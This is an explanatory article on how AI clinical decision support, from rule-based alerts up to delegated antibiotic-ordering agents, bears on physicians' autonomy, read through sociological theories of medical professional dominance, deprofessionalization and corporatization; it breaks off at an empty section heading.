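# AI decision support and the professional autonomy of physicians

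## What is physician autonomy, and what is AI decision support?

Physician autonomy is the freedom of doctors to control their own work. In the narrow sense, it covers decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Sociologists use the term more broadly to include a doctor's say over workload, income, choice of patients and who may judge the results. AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to give a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a suggested drug. Hospitals have used simpler programs of this sort for decades. Recent systems read scans, draft treatment orders and, in a few places, carry out those orders. People disagree about whether these systems take decisions away from doctors or help doctors make them well.

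Some of that disagreement is about facts. A good deal of it comes from people using "autonomy" for different things.

### Whose freedom, and over what

Clinical autonomy is the individual doctor's freedom to decide on diagnosis and treatment. Salvatore, Numerato and Fattore (2018), in *Physicians' professional autonomy and their organizational identification with their hospital*, measured something close to it among Italian hospital doctors, with statements such as "I can hospitalize any patient who, in my opinion, requires it."

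Professional autonomy belongs to the medical profession as a body. Doctors collectively set standards for training and practice, and they judge one another. This collective autonomy can conflict with the autonomy of individual doctors. When a society of cardiologists issues a guideline, for example, each cardiologist has a little less freedom. Doctors seem to mind this less than control by outsiders. In *What doctors think about the impact of managed care tools*, a survey of 1,546 doctors in Geneva in 2007, 35.6% thought that guidelines harmed their autonomy, against 95.3% for utilization review, in which a payer checks whether care was necessary. The difference may be partly because a doctor can ignore a guideline more easily than a payer's refusal.

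Professional dominance, a term from the sociologist Eliot Freidson, means the medical profession's control over its own work and over other health occupations such as nursing and pharmacy. If a legislature lets pharmacists prescribe for simple infections, doctors lose some dominance but keep the same freedom in treating their own patients.

In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), the Tübingen medical ethicists Funer and Wiesing argue that doctors have professional autonomy for the patient's sake. Unlike patients, who may refuse treatment for a bad reason or none, doctors must have good reasons for their decisions, and they need discretion only because general rules cannot anticipate every case. Anything that serves the patient better may therefore rightly limit a doctor's autonomy. If a hospital can prove that doctors decide better with a certain AI tool in a certain kind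 of case, its doctors may not simply ignore the tool, though they may reject a recommendation when they have reasons to think it wrong for a particular patient. To do so, they need enough information about the tool, the skill to weigh its output, and real permission to go against it. The argument depends heavily on the hospital being able to prove that the tool improves decisions.

### Seven components

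In 1986, Schulz and Harrison drew on a survey of physicians to offer a finer breakdown of autonomy, with seven components. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) uses their model to sort research on medical AI.

- Choice of specialty and practice location. A young doctor wants to practise dermatology in a large city, but the health authority pays for no more posts there.
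- Control over earnings. From 1971 to 1974 the Nixon administration's price controls capped increases in American doctors' fees, as Culbertson and Lee recount in *Medicare and Physician Autonomy* (1996).
- Control over the nature and volume of medical tasks. A clinic manager books patients at ten-minute intervals, whatever the doctor thinks they need. Israeli family doctors, in the interviews behind *Becoming Self Employed*, counted control of their own schedules among the attractions of working for themselves.
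- Acceptance of patients. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, became law in 1965, and hospitals had to obey the Civil Rights Act to receive its money. Doctors could no longer segregate their patients in those hospitals. Culbertson and Lee treat this as a limit on clinical autonomy, and few people would want it reversed.
- Control over diagnosis and treatment. A hospital gives each department a fixed drug budget, so the doctor prescribes the cheaper of two drugs.
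- Control over evaluation of care. In South Korea the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service audits doctors' prescribing and sends them reports. One doctor, in *Between government policy, clinical autonomy, and market demands*, compared receiving a report to "a silent threat".
- Control over other professionals. A surgeon refers a patient to a physiotherapist and would like to specify the exercises, but the rules leave that to the physiotherapist.

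Scholars disagree on how to group the components of physician autonomy. Culbertson and Lee count the nature and volume of tasks as clinical components, while Grosser and colleagues group them with earnings and choice of specialty as social and economic freedoms. Both groupings are defensible. A ten-minute appointment, for example, is a matter of scheduling, but it also determines whether the physician has time to examine the patient properly.

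### Kinds of decision support

The simplest kind of decision support is the rule-based alert. A programmer, usually following a committee of clinicians, writes a rule such as "if the record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor orders amoxicillin, show a warning." The doctor can see the rule and judge at once whether it fits the case.

A risk score combines many measurements into one number, such as a 12% chance of sepsis within six hours. Older scores add up points on a card. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a program derives the rules from correlations in large numbers of past records. Someone still has to choose the level that sets off an alarm, and that is a medical judgement. Of the patients whose risk is exactly 5%, nineteen in twenty do not have the condition, so an alarm at 5% makes sense only if one missed case is about as bad as nineteen false alarms. When a hospital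 or software company chooses the level, the doctor inherits that judgement, often without knowing it.

Image-reading tools mark suspicious areas on a scan or tissue slide for the doctor to check. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), Jia and colleagues describe two usual arrangements. Either the doctor reads the image alone and then sees the software's output before making a final decision, or the output is on the screen from the start. Only the first arrangement ensures that the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the output.

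Language-model assistants use the same technology as chatbots and work with text. A doctor can ask one to summarise a long record, list possible diagnoses or draft a referral letter. Unlike an alert, the assistant has no fixed set of outputs, and its answers do not follow written rules that the doctor could inspect.

Developers are now turning these assistants into agents. In *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) defines agents as systems that can plan towards a goal, use other software and adjust their actions to intermediate results. Most of the evidence Ardic found comes from technical tests, early prototypes and conceptual papers, and little comes from routine care. Agents therefore mostly lack the proof that, in Funer and Wiesing's argument, would justify limiting a doctor's discretion.

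### Where advice ends and delegated action begins

An agent that can write an order can also, technically, send it. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a five-level scale for this in November 2026. Here are their levels, applied to a program that helps with antibiotics:

| Level | Name | What the program does | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Puts test results and local resistance rates on one screen | The doctor decides and writes the order |
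| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a drug and a dose | The doctor decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in the order and holds it | The doctor approves this order for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Adjusts the dose as kidney function changes, within preset limits | Nobody approves the single change; the hospital set the limits beforehand |
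| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the whole course over days, switching or stopping drugs as results arrive | Nobody approves the single change, and the plan itself shifts over time |

Liu and Liu draw two boundaries. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that a click can release. Liu and Liu require that click to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The second is between A2 and A3, where advice becomes delegation because the software begins to act without anyone approving the particular case.

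Others have drawn the main dividing line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts it at the third level, where AI moves from giving advice to carrying out tasks delegated to it. Doctors and nurses drew a similar line unprompted in the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Liu and Liu's version is still a proposal. They illustrate it with documented systems and invented scenarios, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

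A2 is easily weakened, because clinicians can come to approve outputs by reflex. The American Medical Informatics Association, in its *Proposed Policy Positions*, calls the phrase "human-in-the-loop" widely endorsed but poorly defined. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has tried to define it in a draft posted on November 24, which is not yet law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft. A licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample of outputs would not count, nor would letting orders go ahead unless somebody stops them, nor would review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. By that standard, a hospital that installed a program at A2 but gave one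 doctor several hundred orders to confirm in a shift could be running it at something close to A3. Liu and Liu allow for this, since they grade a task and an action within a particular workflow, not the software itself.

Most clinical AI in use still operates under substantial human supervision, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*. One exception is a pilot in Utah in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. That system appears to be at A3.

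The "autonomy" on this scale is the software's, and it is not simply the inverse of the doctor's. A hospital can install a purely advisory A1 tool and discipline doctors who refuse its advice, which leaves them very little freedom. A doctor who gladly hands over routine dose adjustments to an A3 tool may hardly feel the loss of autonomy.

### An antibiotic tool for sepsis

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have to start antibiotics quickly, usually before a laboratory has identified the bacterium, so the first choice is an educated guess. The patient may die if the drug covers too few kinds of bacteria, but an unnecessarily broad drug helps resistant bacteria spread. The KINBIOTICS project in Germany developed an AI tool for this choice. Grosser and colleagues interviewed seven hospital doctors for *Investigating the Potential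 Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (2026), and most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy. Suppose another hospital installs a similar tool at A1. The tool recommends a drug and a dose, and the doctor writes the order.

AI decision support can do most to increase or reduce doctors' autonomy in diagnosis and treatment. For example, a doctor two years out of medical school, working alone at night, could use a recommendation based on local resistance data to prescribe without waking a consultant. Participants in four of the seven qualitative studies that Grosser and colleagues reviewed in 2025 expected gains of this kind, especially for less experienced doctors. In five of the studies, participants worried that AI would encroach on clinical decisions. This could happen without a formal rule if, for instance, a hospital requires a written reason each time a doctor rejects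 the tool's advice. Agreeing is then quicker, and a doctor who agrees for years may lose the skill to choose unaided. These are mostly expectations, because only one of the seven studies recruited people who had used medical AI. The others showed participants descriptions or videos.

Researchers can even disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative. One of those studies listed closer adherence to guidelines as a benefit of AI, but Grosser and colleagues point out that strict adherence reduces a doctor's control over treatment under Schulz and Harrison's model. If the sepsis tool nudges everyone towards the guideline drug, patients may do better while doctors have less autonomy, and Funer and Wiesing would see nothing wrong with that.

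AI decision support changes how care is evaluated because it leaves a record. An auditor who wanted to question a prescription used to need another doctor to reread the chart. Now the hospital can count how often each doctor departs from the tool's recommendations and rank doctors by that count. The same record could help a doctor who often overrides the tool and whose patients recover, by providing evidence of good judgement that few doctors have had.

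Control over other professionals could shift towards nurses. If the hospital permits it, a nurse who sees the recommendation before the doctor arrives may give the first dose based on it. The hospital's infection specialist could lose more control than the ward doctors, because colleagues would no longer need to call for advice. Or the specialist may gain a new role, deciding what the tool is allowed to recommend.

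The tool could change the nature and volume of a doctor's tasks by reducing the time spent searching through results. Participants in all seven studies expected AI to make work more efficient, though in three of them some doubted it would save time, given the effort of entering data, fixing errors and training staff. The manager decides whether the doctor spends a saved half-hour with patients or on extra admissions.

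The effects on the remaining components are more speculative, and none of the seven studies addressed earnings or acceptance of patients. A hospital could tie bonuses to following the tool's advice. It could also use the tool's estimates to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, which would give ward doctors less choice of patients. The tool could affect choice of specialty and location too. A doctor might be more willing to work in a rural hospital that has no infection specialist, while trainees hoping to become infection specialists might find fewer posts.

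One tool on one ward can strengthen one component of a doctor's autonomy and threaten another, largely because different people control the different components. The doctor at the bedside has most of the say over a prescription, whoever holds the log has most of the say over evaluation, and the employer or insurer decides pay. The effect also differs between doctors. The same recommendation benefits the junior doctor on the night shift and takes a role away from the infection specialist.

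Long before AI, doctors had more autonomy in some parts of their work than in others. *Have the welfare professions lost autonomy* compared Swedish doctors and teachers and found that both had lost autonomy mainly over the organisation and evaluation of their work, and least over individual decisions. Salvatore and colleagues surveyed Italian hospital doctors, who rated their clinical freedom at 0.83 on a scale from −3 to +3 and their social and economic freedom at −0.65. Only 13% of the doctors who received the questionnaire returned it, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

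Defending one component of autonomy can weaken another. The economist Uwe Reinhardt, whom Culbertson and Lee cite, argued that American doctors had fought so hard for the right to set their own prices that payers, with no overall budget to enforce, began second-guessing individual treatments instead. A hospital could create a similar trade-off by offering its doctors better pay and lighter schedules in return for prescribing the drug the sepsis tool recommends. Doctors who accepted would have more control over their earnings and tasks, but less over what they prescribe.

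## How did doctors gain their authority, and who has challenged it?

The sociologists Light and Levine (1988) made a broader version of Reinhardt's argument in *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*. They argued that the profession's long campaign for control helped create the forces that later restricted it. Their article appeared in a special issue of the *Milbank Quarterly*, a health policy journal, on whether doctors were losing their power. The contributors largely agreed about what was changing in medicine but disagreed about what it meant.

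### How American doctors won control

Around 1900, many American doctors worked on terms others set. Railroads, mines and lumber companies hired thousands of company doctors. Ordinary firms, government departments and fraternal lodges put medical care out to bid, often for a fixed sum per person. Reports from various cities estimated that a quarter to a third of the population got care under such contracts.

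Medical leaders set out to end this. They got medical licensing boards reinstated, with examinations that tested the new scientific curriculum. Many medical schools could not meet its demands and closed. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a report on the gap between what medicine knew and what doctors did. The sociologist Fredric Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, dates the profession's autonomy to about that year and describes it as a bargain in which organised medicine, chiefly the American Medical Association (AMA), received near-monopoly powers in return for promising good care.

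Hospitals gave the profession a place to work and a way to discipline its members. Religious orders, charities and communities invested immense sums in hospitals without gaining control over the doctors. A doctor who was not in good standing with the local medical society could lose the right to treat patients in hospitals. These societies also urged members not to bid against one another for contracts and threatened to expel those who did. Employers mostly stopped providing care themselves and instead helped pay for care from independent doctors.

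Doctors' authority finally extended to payment. Companies, lodges and medical societies tried prepaid plans when the Depression left hospitals short of money. The AMA opposed any middleman between doctor and patient, but the hospitals were desperate. The American Hospital Association chose the kind of plan that would provoke doctors least, a nonprofit one that did not compete, left medical practice alone and covered only hospital bills. This became Blue Cross, run by doctors and hospital administrators or trustees, and doctors later set up Blue Shield on similar lines. The profession also helped defeat proposals for national insurance.

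Light and Levine's more original point is that doctors left the businesses around medical care to others. From 1906 the AMA campaigned against patent medicines and in favour of drugs it had tested and approved. This created a protected market in which drug companies grew rich and came to influence prescribing. Corporations moved into devices, laboratories, hospital supply and insurance in the same way, until medical care itself was the only large sector they had not entered. Meanwhile doctors ordered every test and procedure that might help, whatever it cost, and the bills eventually drove employers and government to look for controls.

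### Professional dominance

Before 1970 most sociologists defined a profession by its long training and its dedication to service. Freidson questioned both criteria in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), asking how long the training had to be and how anyone could measure the difference between a doctor's devotion to service and a waiter's. He concluded that control over its own work set medicine apart.

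Doctors' authority depends on more than autonomy. A lighthouse keeper, to adapt an example of Wolinsky's, has a kind of autonomy because nobody bothers to interfere. Medicine differs because law and formal institutions protect its autonomy, and because doctors also control other people's work. They direct and evaluate nurses, who have no formal power to evaluate doctors.

An occupation can go some way towards this position on its own by setting educational requirements, writing a code of ethics, forming an association and showing that its work is valuable. But only the state can grant autonomy, and it does so only if the public believes that the occupation puts service first. On Freidson's theory, the grant doesn't depend on whether the members really do so.

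Light and Levine sort the sources of doctors' dominance into control over their own work, control over the work of others, the deference that people show to healers, and power inside institutions. Each can strengthen the next. For example, a law gives doctors the sole right to prescribe, so hospitals put them in charge. Patients see this and defer to doctors, which makes the next law easier to win. Light and Levine think deference is the most fundamental source and the one a profession can lose without noticing.

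Freidson criticised the result. Doctors practised where they wanted to, which left millions of people short of care. Society had given the profession collective autonomy on the understanding that it would police itself, but individual doctors invoked their clinical autonomy to obstruct that policing. Freidson wrote that medicine had acquired "a self-deceiving vision of the objectivity and reliability of its knowledge". He blamed the profession's structure rather than the people it recruited, and thought any occupation that answers to nobody outside itself could develop the same faults.

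By 1985 Freidson was defending a narrower claim, that doctors remained dominant because they still controlled subordinate health workers and held the power of licensure. Light and Levine found this unsatisfying. The original theory had described a dominance that kept growing and hardly allowed for decline, and they thought the new version left out most of what had changed in fifteen years.

### Deprofessionalization

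In 1973 Marie Haug, a sociologist at Case Western Reserve University, hypothesized that professions would lose their monopoly on knowledge, the public's belief in their devotion to service, and their authority over clients. Many sociologists at the time expected instead that nearly every occupation would become a profession.

Wolinsky summarises several reasons Haug gave. Computers were opening up medical knowledge, and better-educated patients found it less mysterious. Specialisation made each doctor depend on colleagues and on outsiders such as engineers. Self-help groups and new health occupations gave people alternatives to doctors. Rising costs made it harder to believe that doctors were selfless.

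The best evidence for the deprofessionalization of physicians concerned patients. Haug and Bebe Lavin surveyed the public in 1976 and found that a sizable minority, particularly among younger and better-educated people, were willing to challenge a doctor's authority. In *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization*, Haug (1988) added that patients with chronic conditions can know nearly as much about them as a newly qualified doctor. As evidence of reduced autonomy, Haug cited Medicare's payment rules, which by then set the length of hospital stay the programme would pay for, and the title of a business book, *Managing Doctors*.

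Freidson replied that the theory mistook an absolute change for a relative one. Patients know more than they did, but medical knowledge has also grown, so the gap remains. Freidson also argued that the public had lost confidence in doctors, but no more than in other prestigious groups. In one series of polls, the share of Americans with confidence in medicine fell from 73% in the mid-1960s to 39% in 1985. Even if Freidson was right, these absolute changes could still make patients more likely to refuse a prescription.

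In 1988, Haug concluded that there was considerable evidence for the deprofessionalization hypothesis, though not enough to accept it with 95% confidence, and none for rejecting it. Haug suggested looking again in about 2009. Others had already lost interest. In *Theories at the Crossroads* (1988), the sociologist Frederic Hafferty noticed that the contributors who wrote about other countries mostly introduced deprofessionalization and then ignored it when they discussed their data.

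### Proletarianization and corporatization

Unlike Haug, who looked at doctors and their patients, the sociologist John McKinlay looked at doctors and their employers. He and Joan Arches set out the thesis in 1985, and McKinlay and Stoeckle's *Corporatization and the social transformation of doctoring* (1987) restated it using Karl Marx's account of how craft work becomes factory work. Independent craftsmen first own their workshops and sell what they make. Then they practise the same craft in a factory for wages. The owner next splits the craft into tasks, gives the simpler ones to cheaper workers and hires managers to coordinate them. In the end machines do most of the work and unskilled people mind the machines. In McKinlay and Stoeckle's version, solo doctors are the craftsmen and hospitals are the factories.

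To make their argument testable, McKinlay and Stoeckle listed seven things that an occupation can lose control over: who enters it, what training covers, how members do the work, whom they serve, the tools, the buildings and the pay. They compared doctors in small private practice around 1900 with doctors employed by large organisations in 1986. The earlier doctors typically owned or leased their equipment, hired the staff, set the hours and fees, and thought of patients as their own. By 1986 the organisation owned the equipment and the building, administrators directed the work, salaries were set in advance and the patients were clients of the organisation. McKinlay and Stoeckle judged that all seven had changed.

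In 1985, 47% of American doctors under 36 were salaried, compared with 19.4% of those over 55. The share was 45.5% among women and 23.5% among men. The number of doctors had grown by 36% during the 1970s while the population grew by 8%, which made it harder for young doctors to refuse a salaried post.

Freidson accepted most of this but concluded that the profession as a whole had lost nothing, because even if individual doctors were taking more orders, the orders came from other doctors. McKinlay and Stoeckle answered that a doctor who becomes a full-time administrator has a new job to protect and will put the hospital's finances first. They cited a survey in which a majority of doctors did not believe that their medical directors represented the interests of the medical staff. This is a good answer, but the survey shows only what doctors thought of their directors, not what the directors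 did.

Wolinsky objected that proletarians do not usually earn as much as doctors. Doctors' average income rose from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, which Wolinsky counted as a real gain. The gain was small, because consumer prices nearly tripled over the same period. McKinlay and Arches had already shifted the argument to surplus value, the difference between what workers produce and what their employer pays them. Even a well-paid doctor can be exploited in that sense, so high incomes do not disprove the theory, but this also makes it harder to test. McKinlay and Stoeckle made testing harder still by writing that doctors' "false consciousness" hides their proletarianization from them and that perhaps only later historians will be able to see it.

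Light and Levine raised a more damaging objection to McKinlay's claim that employers use specialisation to break up a craft. American doctors had pursued specialisation energetically since the turn of the century, for the money, the prestige and the more interesting work, and there seemed to be no evidence that they had lost skill or income as a result.

Corporatization keeps much of the same description without the Marxism. It means that doctors come under corporate controls such as utilization review, incentive pay and limits on how they practise. Hafferty reports that McKinlay's switch to this term was mostly cosmetic and that doctors liked the argument much better under the new name. Light and Levine thought the concept worth keeping if it covered both the companies that were managing doctors and the doctors who were themselves becoming businesses by turning their offices into centres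 for outpatient tests and treatment.

They also took from the sociologist Charles Derber the idea that professionals can lose control over the ends of their work while keeping control over its techniques. A surgeon might operate as she thinks best in a hospital that has stopped offering the operations its patients most need. Derber believed that most professionals adapt by persuading themselves that doing the work well is what matters.

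### Did doctors ever dominate?

Vicente Navarro (1988), in *Professional Dominance or Proletarianization?*, rejected both descriptions of doctors. Navarro, who taught health policy at Johns Hopkins University, argued that doctors had never been the strongest force in medicine and so could not have lost that position. He held that the elite chose the kind of medicine it wanted, whereas the usual history says doctors persuaded the elite of their value. In nineteenth-century Germany, reformers such as Rudolf Virchow blamed much disease on poverty and political conditions and called for social change. The industrial class preferred a medicine that attributed disease to germs and treated the individual body. Early in the twentieth century, the American industrial class backed the same model by putting Flexner's recommendations into effect, with the Rockefeller Foundation as a prominent sponsor.

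Navarro's strongest example is health insurance. Other countries with medical associations as powerful as the AMA got national health programmes, while the United States did not. Navarro argued that those countries succeeded because they also had mass labour movements. The comparison suggests that the AMA's opposition, which many people blame, cannot be the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that labour movements are the explanation, since the countries differ in many other ways.

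Navarro also firmly rejected the idea that doctors were becoming proletarians. By Navarro's account, most Marxist scholars reserve that word for supervised manual workers who have no credentials and no authority over others, whereas doctors hold state licences and supervise other people. The label could also mislead politically, because it implies that doctors will side with labour, which their associations have rarely done.

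Part of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "dominance". Navarro used it to mean the greatest power over medicine as a whole. Freidson, at least by 1985, meant control over the other health occupations. Both claims could be true, since doctors could direct nurses' work while insurers controlled the money.

The sociologist David Coburn also criticised this weak point, by placing dominance, autonomy and subordination on one continuum of control. Freidson's early work was about dominance, meaning power over others, but his later defence relied more and more on autonomy, meaning freedom from others' power. On Coburn's continuum, a profession that moves from dominance to autonomy has lost some control, so Freidson had conceded, without admitting it, the decline that his later work set out to deny.

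Hafferty tried to find out what Freidson would accept as decline. Freidson had named some conditions. One was a split between the doctors who set rules and the doctors who follow them, deep enough that ordinary doctors no longer regarded the rule-setters as real colleagues. Wolinsky's stricter test was whether doctors who become administrators give up practice completely and permanently. Freidson also worried about growing competition between doctors and the collapse of informal peer review. Researchers could look for all of these.

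Freidson, who criticized the medical profession in 1970, later became something of a defender of it. *Medical professionalism in a commercialized health care market* reports his view that medical work is wholly unsuited to control by the market, government or business, and that only a profession can conduct it properly.

### Countervailing powers

Donald Light, first author on the Milbank overview, later developed a theory that does not assume any one group stays dominant. In his account, the profession, the state, payers, corporations and patients check one another, and the balance of power shifts.

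1. One party gains the upper hand. In the United States by the middle of the twentieth century, this was the medical profession.
2. That party follows its own priorities further than the others can tolerate. American doctors favoured specialised treatment, took little interest in prevention or chronic illness, and ran up costs.
3. The others organise. Employers and government stopped simply paying the bills and began to review treatment, profile doctors and put contracts out to bid, as companies had done before 1910.
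4. A new balance forms, which has faults of its own and so gives somebody else a reason to push back.

Light called the reaction of American payers the "buyers' revolt". Light (2015), in *Alienation and Stress among Doctors*, reprinted a table from 1988 that sets out the change. In condensed form:

| | When providers drive the system | When buyers drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | People hold a sacred trust in doctors | Buyers distrust doctors' values, decisions and even competence |
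| Clinical decisions | Doctors alone decide | Buyers closely monitor decisions, their cost and their efficacy |
| Priorities | The latest specialised treatment | Prevention, primary care and patients' ability to function |
| Money | Doctors set fees and do what seems best | Buyers pay a fixed sum and hold doctors to account |
| Legal power | Doctors shape the organisation of care and face no competition | Doctors have minimal power over either |
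| New technology | Protected markets reward any new device | Buyers restrain development |
| Organisation | Cottage industry | Corporate industry |
| Typical excesses | Overtreatment, harm from treatment, high cost, fragmented care | Undertreatment, cuts, obstructed access, paperwork |

McKinlay's proletarianization thesis holds that doctors steadily lose control, whereas Light expected each arrangement to go wrong in its own way. Light thought the shift towards accountability had been good for patients on the whole, because doctors' outcomes kept improving under closer control, even if many doctors were unhappy about it. Some of that improvement probably came from better drugs and techniques, which would have arrived anyway.

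The English National Health Service (NHS) offers a test outside the United States, in a system where the government is the main buyer of care and pays for it out of taxes. In *The Reform of the English National Health Service*, Speed and Gabe used more than 100 press releases and reports to follow the passage of the Health and Social Care Act of 2012. These came from the government, medical bodies, a patients' charity and organisations representing private providers. The Act replaced the government's duty to provide a comprehensive health service with a duty to promote one. Local groups led by general practitioners (GPs) would buy care for their patients, and private and voluntary organisations could compete with NHS hospitals to supply it. Ministers could then blame local management if services fell short.

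The government presented the reforms as putting patients first, which made them awkward to oppose. In January 2011 the Royal Colleges, the professional bodies of the medical specialties, together supported the reforms in principle. The British Medical Association called them a "massive gamble" but welcomed a bigger role for clinicians. The Patients Association liked the promises to patients and worried mainly that GPs would think of their budgets. When criticism grew, the government paused the bill and convened a forum of 44 people, 26 of them health professionals. Only three members had engaged critically with the bill in public, and none had opposed it. The forum recommended adding a hospital doctor, a nurse and lay members to each buying group.

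By March 2012, sixteen of the Royal Colleges, or 80%, had called for ministers to drop the bill or amend it substantially. The most outspoken critic was the Royal College of General Practitioners, whose members had stood to gain most at the outset. The opposition came too late, and the bill passed with over 2,000 amendments but its main proposals intact. Speed and Gabe concluded that the medical bodies had spent their effort countering one another instead of the government.

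Because public statements don't show what people bargained for in private, the study is better evidence of how each side presented itself than of why the government won. The buyers' revolt was also odd in that it gave the budget to doctors. The government weakened the profession's collective voice but gave one branch of it more formal power than before.

*The system of alignments challenging physician professional dominance* (Hartley, 2002) compared the competition between doctors and certified nurse-midwives in selected US states and managed care plans, which are insurance schemes that control the care they pay for. Consumers, health administrators, state policy and managed care each weakened the doctors' position. They also worked together as a system, which increased the competition and weakened the doctors' dominance further.

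### Restratification and jurisdiction

The quarrels among the Royal Colleges show that doctors do not always act as one group. Freidson explained such divisions as restratification. As outside demands for evaluation grow, some doctors take on the work of setting standards and supervising, and the position of ordinary practitioners changes most. In Freidson's view, this helps medicine as a whole stay in control, because doctors still write the rules. It would also explain why the Geneva doctors in the previous section minded guidelines much less than payers' reviews.

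McDonald (2012), in *Restratification revisited*, used interviews to examine Freidson's idea of restratification in primary care in England and California. Waring (2014), in *Restratification, Hybridity and Professional Elites*, reviewed the wider research, which tends to support Freidson's account of what is happening, since more and more doctors combine professional and managerial roles. His explanation of why it happens is still disputed, as is the question of whose interests these doctors serve. McKinlay and Stoeckle's survey of opinion about medical directors bears on this dispute.

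Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) focuses on the boundaries between occupations. A jurisdiction is an occupation's recognised claim to a kind of work. When one occupation gains jurisdiction, a neighbouring one often loses it, and occupations argue over these claims in law, in public and in the workplace.

American doctors were losing some of these arguments in the 1980s. Nurses in 21 states could prescribe a wide range of drugs, pharmacists in Florida could prescribe for minor ailments, and physical therapists in 16 states could see patients without a doctor's referral. In a case brought by chiropractors, a federal court found that the AMA and its members had conspired to eliminate chiropractic as a profession, but it also affirmed that doctors should control care in acute hospitals. More recently, *Organizational Powers* has treated the clinics run by American retailers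 as another case of a profession losing jurisdiction.

Abbott also considered what happens when expertise is built into a machine or program. It becomes a commodity that a company can own and sell and that people outside the profession can use. The profession then has to base its claim to authority on what the product cannot do. If sepsis software chooses the antibiotic, for example, the doctor's claim depends on recognising the patient for whom that choice is wrong, and an experienced nurse or pharmacist may claim to do this too.

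### Outside the United States

Most of these theories start from the American doctor of about 1950, who was self-employed, set the fees and answered to nobody. Doctors in many countries never had that independence, and Hafferty's review of the 1988 issue shows how poorly some of the theories apply there.

- In Britain, Gerald Larkin argued, state involvement does not necessarily reduce medical power. Under some conditions a more bureaucratic system can even extend it. Doctors there had never won complete control over rival occupations in the first place.
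- In Italy, according to Elliott Krause, political parties ran much of the health system and divided specialists from generalists. Krause called the professional dominance theory incomplete, ethnocentric and irrelevant there.
- In Finland, Elianne Riska found both patterns side by side. Women doctors in municipal health centres worked under conditions that resembled proletarianization, while men held the specialised posts that carried autonomy and set the norms.
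- Doctors in Canada and Australia fitted Freidson better. Coburn, who wrote on Canada, still objected that Freidson treated doctors as too uniform, given how specialists and generalists had split during strikes over extra charges to patients.

Mark Field's *The Position of the Soviet Physician* (1988) described Soviet doctors as having almost no power as a group but a great deal over their individual patients. Julie Brown doubted that the revolution had deprofessionalized Russian doctors, because they had not been autonomous before it.

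*Medical Personnel*, an older encyclopedia article, reports that doctors' economic and political autonomy varies from country to country, but that the profession everywhere seemed fairly free to decide which practices were scientifically acceptable. If so, theories about income and ownership will fit the United States best, and theories about knowledge should apply more widely. AI decision support bears on doctors' freedom to judge medical practices, the part of their autonomy that varied least between countries.

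### What the 1988 authors said about computers

Several Milbank contributors discussed diagnostic software. Light and Levine were already describing systems that diagnosed more accurately than the average specialist, and they cited a computer protocol for predicting heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain.

Haug called computer technology the greatest threat to the monopoly of medical knowledge. Schoolchildren were learning to use personal computers, and knowing how to get an answer from a machine might soon matter more than knowing the answer oneself. Computers could store anything that people could codify, including the results of experience. Haug added that the effect should not be overestimated, because so much of medicine is uncertain, although most people at the time seemed to be underestimating it.

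Freidson replied that members of the profession decide what goes into the computer and how, and that only they can interpret what comes out. He argued that open access to stored data would mean little as long as this knowledge gap lasted.

Light and Levine granted that a small group of doctors might help write the programs, but thought the main effect was that software turned professional skill into explicit rules, which outsiders could use to measure doctors. Programs that compared medical practices were defining normal practice and identifying the doctors who departed from it. So doctors could build the software and still lose control through it. Hafferty wanted someone to check this by counting the doctors who build and run such systems and asking whether they still think of themselves as doctors.

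Freidson's reply holds up best for rule-based alerts, where a committee of clinicians can read and change every rule. It holds up less well for risk scores that a program derives from past records, since no doctor chose the rules and often no doctor can state them. Haug's prediction fits language-model assistants better than it fit anything available in 1988, because patients can ask questions and get answers in ordinary words. Light and Levine's argument applies to any kind of software, as long as there is a record of what the tool recommended and what the doctor did.

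### What each theory predicts

The predictions below extend the theorists' arguments, which were not about hospital AI, to a tool such as the one for sepsis.

| Theory | What should happen when an AI tool enters a hospital |
|---|---|
| Professional dominance | Doctors choose the tool, interpret its output and decide which other staff may use it |
| Deprofessionalization | Patients and other staff get similar advice without a doctor, and question doctors more |
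| Proletarianization | The hospital splits up the work, gives parts of it to cheaper staff and expects the remaining doctors to work faster |
| Corporatization | Managers build the tool into reviews, targets and pay, while some doctors profit from selling such tools |
| Navarro's class analysis | Companies and the state decide what the tool is for, and doctors keep their licences and their rank |
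| Countervailing powers | Whoever controls the tool overreaches, and the other parties organise against them |
| Restratification | A few doctors set the thresholds and rules, and the rest follow them |
| Jurisdiction | Nurses, pharmacists and doctors renegotiate who may act on the tool's advice |

At first, the same arrangement could seem to fit several of these theories. A committee of senior doctors that sets a sepsis tool's alarm threshold would fit both professional dominance and restratification, and it would also fit corporatization if the committee took its targets from the finance department. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would have to find out who can overrule the committee and whether the doctors on the ward still regard its members as colleagues.

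## Are doctors less satisfied when they lose control over decisions?

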